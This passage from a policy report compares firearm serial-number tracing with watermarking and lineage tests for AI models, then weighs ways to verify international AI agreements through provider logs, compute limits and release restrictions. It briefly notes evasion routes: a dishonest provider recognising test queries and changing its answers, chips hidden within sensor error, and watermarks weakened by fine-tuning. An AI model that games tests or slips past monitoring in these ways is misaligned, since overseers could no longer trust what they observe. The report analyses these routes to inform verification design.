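Two other appeals courts have since upheld the ban. The Second Circuit did so for much the same reason as the Fourth (Bloomberg Law, *Second Circuit Upholds Firearm Serial Number Obliteration Law*, 2025). The Seventh Circuit instead relied on history, comparing the ban with early American laws under which officials marked, inventoried and inspected guns for militia service (Bloomberg Law, *Ban on Firearms With Obliterated Serial Numbers Upheld on Appeal*, 2026).

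### Guns made from kits

A ban on removing serial numbers doesn't cover guns that never had them. Companies used to sell kits of nearly finished parts that buyers could assemble at home. The parts had no serial numbers, and buyers didn't go through background checks. Police recovered 1,629 suspected privately made guns in 2017 and 27,232 in 2022, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*. Part of the increase reflects better training of officers to recognise and report such guns.

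A federal rule that took effect on 24 August 2022 made clear that some gun kits already count as firearms, so their sellers must mark them with serial numbers and keep records. The rule also requires licensed dealers to put a serial number on any unmarked gun they take into stock. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to reject the argument that the rule was invalid for every kit. It did not decide how unfinished a kit must be to fall outside the law.

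The rule may yet change. ATF addressed it in a 2026 set of questions and answers about regulatory reform, which mentioned continuing legal reviews of its "more technically challenging rules". A separate proposal would let dealers discard sales records after 20 or 30 years instead of keeping them indefinitely, with a similar limit for the records of closed dealers, according to *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*. Once those records were discarded, investigators could no longer use them to trace an older gun to its buyer, even if its serial number were legible.

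Some evidence suggests that regulating kit sellers helped. Recoveries of privately made guns rose by less than 1% in 2023, the smallest increase on record. The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, takes this as a sign that regulation was reversing the trend. Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, reports that recoveries of guns from Polymer80, a kit maker, fell 43% between 2022 and 2024. But Polymer80 also faced lawsuits and state laws, so the drop can't be attributed to the federal rule alone. 3D-printed guns became more common over the same period.

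### Restoring a removed number

Laboratories can sometimes recover a serial number that has been removed. Stamping a digit compresses the metal beneath it and distorts the metal's crystal structure. If someone files the surface smooth, part of the distorted layer may remain. This layer reacts to certain chemicals differently from the metal around it, so treating the surface with them can make the digits faintly visible again.

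The result depends on the type of metal, how the maker applied the number and how much of the distorted layer is left. Engraving cuts metal away instead of compressing it, so it leaves less to recover. Even a partial number can help if other details, such as the gun's make, narrow down the missing digits.

ATF's count of failed traces leaves out any gun whose serial number a laboratory restores and whose trace then identifies a buyer, so the count can't show how often restoration works. Calculating a success rate would require a count of every restoration attempt, and one laboratory's rate would not necessarily apply to another that received different guns.

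### Tracing between countries

Many guns cross borders before police recover them. At least 36% of the guns that Mexican authorities traced in 2022 and 2023 were originally bought in the United States, according to The Trace. Mexican police can often learn who bought them because American dealers have the records and ATF accepts foreign trace requests.

Two international instruments are meant to make this kind of help normal. The UN Firearms Protocol, adopted in 2001, is a treaty that binds the states that join it, and the United States has not joined. The International Tracing Instrument of 2005 covers all UN members but is only a political commitment.

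| | UN Firearms Protocol | International Tracing Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | A unique mark at manufacture, usually with the maker, country and serial number, and a further mark on import | A unique mark at manufacture that is durable and, as far as technically possible, recoverable |
| Records | At least 10 years | Indefinitely if possible; at least 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 for others |
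| Cooperation | States help each other trace guns, within their available means | States name a contact point and respond to requests |
| Removed marks | States must make illegal removal a crime | States decide how to enforce marking |

Both instruments give governments ways to avoid helping. The Protocol doesn't cover transfers between states, or other transfers by a state where applying it would harm national security. Under the Tracing Instrument, a state can refuse a request on national security grounds, but must explain why.

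Compliance is hard to judge. States are supposed to report on the Tracing Instrument every two years, but many miss reports, and no international body inspects their gun records. Reviews therefore rely heavily on what governments say about themselves. A law that requires marking doesn't show that a ministry can find a 25-year-old record when another country asks for it. States have also repeatedly discussed polymer and 3D-printed weapons at review meetings, because these are harder to mark durably than steel ones.

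### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The experience of ATF and the courts is with guns, so applying it to AI models requires inference, though some parallels are close.

A gun with its serial number removed resembles a model without a working watermark, because in both cases the investigator has evidence but no identifier to trace. However, the gun usually shows signs of tampering, whereas the model's unmarked text looks like any other text. People also remove serial numbers on purpose, while a hobbyist can weaken a watermark unintentionally by fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task, such as writing better recipes. A ban modelled on 922(k) would have to require knowledge, as 922(k) does, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that someone knew about an invisible mark.

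False marks are a problem in both fields. ATF warns that privately made guns sometimes have counterfeit or duplicate markings, which can send police after the wrong lead. Even a genuine watermark can mislead investigators, because anyone with the weights can produce marked text.

Restoring a serial number resembles testing a seized model's weights for descent from a known base model. Both methods work because manufacturing leaves changes deeper than the visible surface. But a lineage test identifies only the equivalent of a make and model, whereas a restored serial number points to one gun. Knowing that a weapon was a Glock 9mm pistol would not identify its buyer, since about 119,000 of the guns that ATF traced in 2022 and 2023, nearly 12% of the total, were Glock 9mm pistols.

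A gun kit is like an unmarked base model in that both let a person produce something that works without leaving the usual record. The 2022 rule regulated the companies that sold kits, and a law could similarly require developers and repositories to release only marked models. But each kit makes one gun, while a single download of a model can supply any number of operators, including people who had no contact with the regulated company. 3D-printed guns are a closer match because their designs are also files that anyone can copy.

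Police also compare the marks that guns leave on spent cartridge cases, which is the nearest equivalent to recognising a model by its writing. ATF says its ballistic imaging network produced 193,269 leads in fiscal year 2025. The method can link two shootings to one weapon because even guns of the same type leave slightly different marks. But unmodified copies of a model share the same writing patterns, so matching text could link two operations only if both used the same private derivative.

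### Why copying breaks the system

Firearm tracing depends on each serial number belonging to one gun, which one person buys. A watermark in published weights is the same in every copy, so even a perfect match doesn't show whose copy was used.

A repository could in principle fix this by giving each downloader a slightly different version and keeping a list of who received which. A seized model would then lead to its first downloader, just as a gun leads to its first buyer. This would be a true serial number for weights, but it would have serious weaknesses:

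- People who compared their copies could find out where the marks were.
- Users could no longer check that a download was intact by comparing its hash with a single published value, as many do now.
- Fine-tuning could weaken the individual marks, as it weakens other watermarks.
- The downloader would often not be the operator.

The last weakness would probably be worse for models than for guns. People who share a model keep their own copy, unlike people who pass on a gun. Someone whose copy is stolen may never find out, whereas a gun owner may notice the theft and report it. The purchaser is known to have the gun in only 13% of traced cases, so the downloader of a popular model may very rarely be the operator.

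Investigators would also need the model to read its individual mark, unless the mark appeared in the model's writing. Police often recover the gun, but investigators of an influence campaign usually have only its articles, so they would first have to find the operator's computer.

### Lessons that still apply

Tracing depends more on good records than on durable marks. About twice as many traces failed because of missing dealer records as because of damaged serial numbers, even in a system with half a century of practice, legal duties and regular inspections. A law that requires watermarks on AI models, but doesn't require anyone to record who obtained them, would let investigators identify a model without giving them the records to trace who obtained it.

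Those records also have to last. Only about 20% of the guns that ATF traced to a purchaser in 2023 had been sold within the previous year. If dealers had been allowed to destroy their records after 12 months, most of these traces would have failed. China's six-month minimum for records of unlabelled AI content might be enough for a fast-moving influence campaign, but not for an operation that investigators discover years later. The rule about closed dealers is also worth copying, because logs could disappear when a hosting company or model repository shuts down.

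Records of AI models' lineage are often incomplete, and fewer than 40% of models on Hugging Face have a documented parent. If each link in a chain of two derivatives had an independent 40% chance of being documented, the full chain would be documented only 16% of the time. Investigators can often fill such gaps by comparing the models' weights, whereas examining a gun cannot replace a missing sales record.

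Serial-number tracing would suit processors better than models. Like a gun, a data-centre chip can have its own serial number, passes through a known supplier and can't be copied. If investigators seized a cluster that had run a large open-weight model, they might be able to use the chips' serial numbers to find the company that bought the hardware. That company might have resold it or rented it out, so investigators would still need the company's records to identify the operator.

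## What an international agreement can still rely on

States could promise not to use AI for certain operations, to keep and share provider logs, to limit or monitor large-scale computing, or to restrict the release of weights. Checking the first promise depends on attribution, and investigators can rarely attribute an operation to a careful operator who uses a downloaded model. Checking the other three depends on it less, because inspectors can also examine records, count chips or download a published model.

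### Promises about use

To enforce a ban on certain uses of AI, an accuser has to prove both who ran an operation and that it used AI. An agreement could remove the second requirement by banning the operation whether or not it used AI. Suppose investigators can prove who ran 40% of covert influence campaigns, and can prove the use of AI in half of those cases. They could then enforce a ban on AI-enabled campaigns 20% of the time, and a ban on all covert campaigns 40% of the time. The Biological Weapons Convention is similarly broad, banning biological weapons whatever their method of production. But a broader ban is harder to negotiate, because a state might agree to give up AI-written propaganda but not propaganda altogether.

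An agreement could also require each state to stop hostile operations on its territory once another state reports them. The reporting state would have to locate a server but not prove that a government gave the orders. This would suit cases like BOSSAI, where investigators located the operator but found no sponsor. It would not help if the operator rented a server in a country outside the agreement.

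### Why averages mislead

A government might judge a ban by the share of violations it expects to catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators would trace an operation to the responsible state 60% of the time if it used a hosted model, 20% if it ran on rented processors and 5% if it ran on the operator's own hardware. If 80 of 100 operations used hosted models, 15 ran on rented processors and five ran on the operators' own hardware, investigators would trace about 51, and the ban would seem to work fairly well.

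But a state that plans to break the agreement can choose its own hardware and face a risk of only 5%, so 5% is the figure that matters. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, apply the same reasoning to verification in general. A violator who wants to avoid detection will target the weakest part of the system, so the chance of detection there is the chance of detection overall. For an operator choosing how to run a model, this gives

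$$P = \min_{r\,:\,c_r \ge c} p_r$$

where p_r is the chance of detection by route r, c_r is the best ability available by that route, and c is the ability that the operation needs. The minimum covers only the routes that are capable enough. If only a closed model could do the job, as happens with new abilities during the capability lag, the operator in the example would face a 60% risk. If an open-weight model could do it but was too large for the operator's own hardware, the risk would be 20%.

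Better provider logs would raise the average detection rate but not the lowest one. If detection on hosted models rose from 60% to 95%, investigators would catch about 79 of the 100 operators, but a state with its own hardware would still face only a 5% risk of detection. Raising detection on owned hardware from 5% to 15% would catch less than one extra operator in 100, but it would triple the risk for the most careful violators.

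The minimum also determines how severe a penalty has to be. If a violator weighs only the gain against the expected penalty, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught. With a 60% chance, it must be more than about 1.7 times the gain, and with a 5% chance, more than 20 times.

This reasoning may make violators seem safer than they are. They may not know the probabilities, or may prefer convenience, as the hacker knaithe did by using DeepSeek's own service. The risk of exposure also grows with each operation. A state that ran 20 independent operations, each with a 5% risk, would have a 64% chance of being exposed at least once. But Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could combine several small violations, each perhaps too minor to notice.

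### States that train their own models

Open-weight models are only part of the cause of this problem. A state that trains its own models, or can order a domestic company to run one for it, has never depended on a foreign provider that might keep logs and share them. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei writes that he most fears an authoritarian government building models more powerful than America's, and he suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. That danger is the same whether or not other models are open-weight.

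An agreement between the United States and China would therefore face this problem even if nobody had published any weights. Testing the other side's public AI services would not solve it. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests can't reveal a disinformation or hacking operation that runs in private, and that a dishonest company might recognise the tests and change its answers.

Open weights give the same independence to private groups and to states that can't train a leading model. A small country's intelligence agency can download a model and run it on some hardware, when it would otherwise need an account with a foreign company, a stolen account or a stolen model. This increases both the number of possible suspects and the number of governments that can plausibly deny an accusation.

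Open-weight models are useful even to powerful states. A cautious agency might use one instead of its own better model, because a seized copy of Llama would not implicate anyone in particular.

### Promises to keep and share logs

A promise to keep logs would help most with operations that use a company's service, including open-weight models run by a hosting company. States could agree how long companies must keep these logs, and each could name a contact point for requests, as they do for firearms under the International Tracing Instrument.

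States could check such a promise without first catching a violator. One government could open ordinary accounts with the other's providers, send harmless requests and ask for the matching records a few months later. A provider that couldn't find them would have broken the rule, though a state that recognised the test accounts could keep records for those alone. Providers could also regularly deposit a cryptographic hash of their logs with a neutral body, which would make later tampering detectable.

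Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume that an uncooperative state has something to hide, and that an agreement can also make refusing to cooperate a procedural offence. Under such an agreement, an accuser could penalise a state for withholding logs without first proving what they contain. This doesn't work for self-hosted models, because the accused government can truthfully say that no provider has a log.

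Log sharing also threatens the privacy of ordinary users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run does. A narrower rule would let a foreign government submit a suspicious text and have the provider disclose only matching requests. But an exact search might miss text that the operator rewrote before publishing, and a looser search would expose more innocent people.

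### Promises about large-scale computing

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on computing because large data centres are much easier to observe than individual uses of a model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs and undeclared data centres. A state can use five without the other side's permission: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report their location or signal a forbidden use.

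These methods don't require anyone to work out which model wrote a text. However, Wasil and colleagues leave the detection of forbidden deployment (the use of a finished model) to future work. They suggest that chips might eventually detect unauthorised code for running models.

The proposals of Baker and colleagues do cover deployment, but only if it uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone:

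- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

A state that ran millions of propaganda agents might be caught this way, but a network the size of CopyCop would use far too little computing power to be noticed. If sensors measured the work of a 10,000-chip cluster to within 1%, for example, an operator could hide the use of up to 100 chips. Interviews and whistleblowers are also less reliable when only a few people know about an operation.

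Baker and colleagues think that chip features and network devices might still work at a small scale. A developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only monitored chips could run it, which would let inspectors account for every use. This would be like a provider log that both sides trust. But encryption can't protect weights that people have already downloaded.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) openly accept this limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a declared facility.

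Scher and colleagues say it isn't feasible to stop people from using open-weight models that already exist, but that it is feasible to stop people from modifying them heavily. The draft therefore bans further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ operations. This limit would not affect the fine-tuning that most covert operators need. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 articles of 700 tokens each takes

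$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (7 \times 10^6) \approx 3.4 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. That is about 30,000 times below the level at which the draft treaty requires any report. This isn't a drafting mistake, because Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, not propaganda.

The limit on clusters could apply to some users of the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3's weights would not fit into the 1.28 terabytes of memory in 16 H100s, so anyone who held all the weights on H100s would need a declared facility. Compressing the model to half its size would bring it below the limit. Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

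Better training methods would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100s today would need less than one in three years, if it took the same time. They would therefore restrict research into better methods, since monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable in any case. They also want an agreement before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control use as well as training, which would require more invasive measures.

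In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are hopeful that inspectors' physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Such access helps with a known data centre, but inspectors can't visit a computer they can't locate.

Work from 2026 has improved the tools, but this gap remains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers ways to check what an AI cluster does without relying on a processor that both sides trust, but not whether the declared work follows the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers the specialised chips in data centres and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to break the rules.

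Ansari comes closest to addressing the problem of use, with ratings of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control a model while it runs. Companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of them. But Ansari rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and treats local use of open-weight models as a gap in coverage. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and gave the same rating for five.

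*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for controls on chips. The methods best suited to treaties mostly need more research or exist only as ideas, while those ready for use have limited value for treaties. It also cites Puri's warning that lowering computing limits far enough to block attacks with very small models would disrupt much legitimate research and business.

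Limits on computing power could still reduce covert misuse by slowing the arrival of more capable open-weight models. Attribution would help enforce those limits. If investigators seized a powerful model and a lineage test linked it to no declared model, they would have reason to look for a secret training run. They would need other evidence to confirm one, because the operator could have disguised a known model.

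### Promises not to release weights

A ban on releasing certain weights is probably the easiest of the four promises to check. A release has to be public to be useful to many people, so inspectors can download the file and test it. If someone publishes a model anonymously, a lineage test may show which developer's work it came from. This is much easier than identifying a model from a few hundred words it generated.

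Proving who published a model is hard, because a government could let a company leak it and then claim that thieves took it. An agreement could discourage this by making developers responsible for protecting their weights, so that a leak would break the rules whether or not it was deliberate. This would give developers a reason to invest in security, but also to hide thefts.

Restricting the release of weights would keep provider logs useful for new abilities. If every leading developer waited two years before releasing weights, and nobody else caught up sooner, logs could cover a new ability for 40% of a five-year agreement, instead of a few months under the current capability lag. The restriction would not affect models that are already public or those that states train for themselves.

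Developers could also remove dangerous knowledge before release. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the training data substantially reduced what models knew about biological risks, in one case for less than 1% of the cost of training. But another team found its filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. It is unclear how well filtering would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

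### The dispute over restricting releases

Whether governments should restrict open-weight models became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing American research through distillation. On 24 July, companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Cybersecurity Dive counts 76 companies behind the letter and 37 behind the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group with a similar aim that launched three days later.

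Amodei replied on the day of the launch. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed, also signed the letter.

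#### Defence

The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Their best example is Hugging Face, which needed an open-weight model to analyse the attack on it. Closed providers could loosen restrictions for approved defenders. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI did this after the attack, when Hugging Face joined its Trusted Access programme. This only partly solves the problem, because a victim without prior approval may lose time and would still have to send sensitive data to an outside company.

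Amodei doubts that access always helps defenders more than attackers. He worries especially about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. The signatories' argument is much stronger for hacking, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it within days. A treaty could therefore restrict models with dangerous biological abilities more tightly than models that are good at finding software flaws.

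#### Research and independence

Open weights let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission. Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1's release made independent safety research possible on a near-frontier model. Attribution research benefits too, because the scientists who developed lineage tests needed public models to compare. Much of this work used small or old models, so restricting only the most capable ones would leave it largely intact. Such a restriction would still prevent outsiders from checking the models that matter most, unless developers gave researchers special access.

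The signatories also object to concentrating advanced AI in a few companies, whose closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Amodei's proposal partly meets this objection, because mandatory tests would also apply to closed models. But a government test would not make a customer less dependent on one supplier.

#### Whether restrictions would work

The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would not make Chinese open-weight models disappear, but would stop Americans from examining them while everyone else could still use them. Amodei agrees that banning American businesses from using these models would do little to prevent misuse, because the criminals who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

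This is a good objection to a national ban but a weaker one to an international agreement that includes China. If Chinese developers also stopped releasing their most dangerous models, there would be fewer new ones for anyone to download. Amodei says mandatory testing would also have to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because it is at risk from them too.

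#### Irreversible spread

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". A government that mistakenly restricts a harmless model can therefore allow its release later, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is released. Delaying release can also do harm, because defenders may leave flaws unfixed that they could have found with the model.

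Irreversibility is also a problem for testing. A model may pass every test and become dangerous a year later, when someone finds a better way to fine-tune it or connects it to new tools. Testers can reduce this risk by trying to remove the model's safeguards before release, but they can't try methods that don't exist yet.

#### What happened after GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 gave some evidence to both sides of the debate over how dangerous open-weight models are. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 30 October 2026), published in the newsletter Interconnects AI, revisits Lambert's claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos model had leaked in April as open weights. GLM-5.3 had by then reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release Lambert saw little public evidence of harm. People who predicted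 that such models would cripple computer systems therefore seemed likely to be wrong.

A wave of serious software vulnerabilities then became public in what some people called "Black October". Lambert now largely stands by the original claim, but is "nervous about it" and admits that "fine" was too vague. The post describes a costly period in which companies have to change how they maintain software, rather than a collapse of public infrastructure. Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker using the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for example, would still have to get victims to visit a particular website.

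The absence of a visible disaster is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but two months is a short trial and provides little evidence about biological risks. The October disclosures don't show that open-weight models were responsible, since people can also use closed models to find flaws. To settle the question, investigators would need to know which models the attackers used, but they usually can't find this out when the models are self-hosted.
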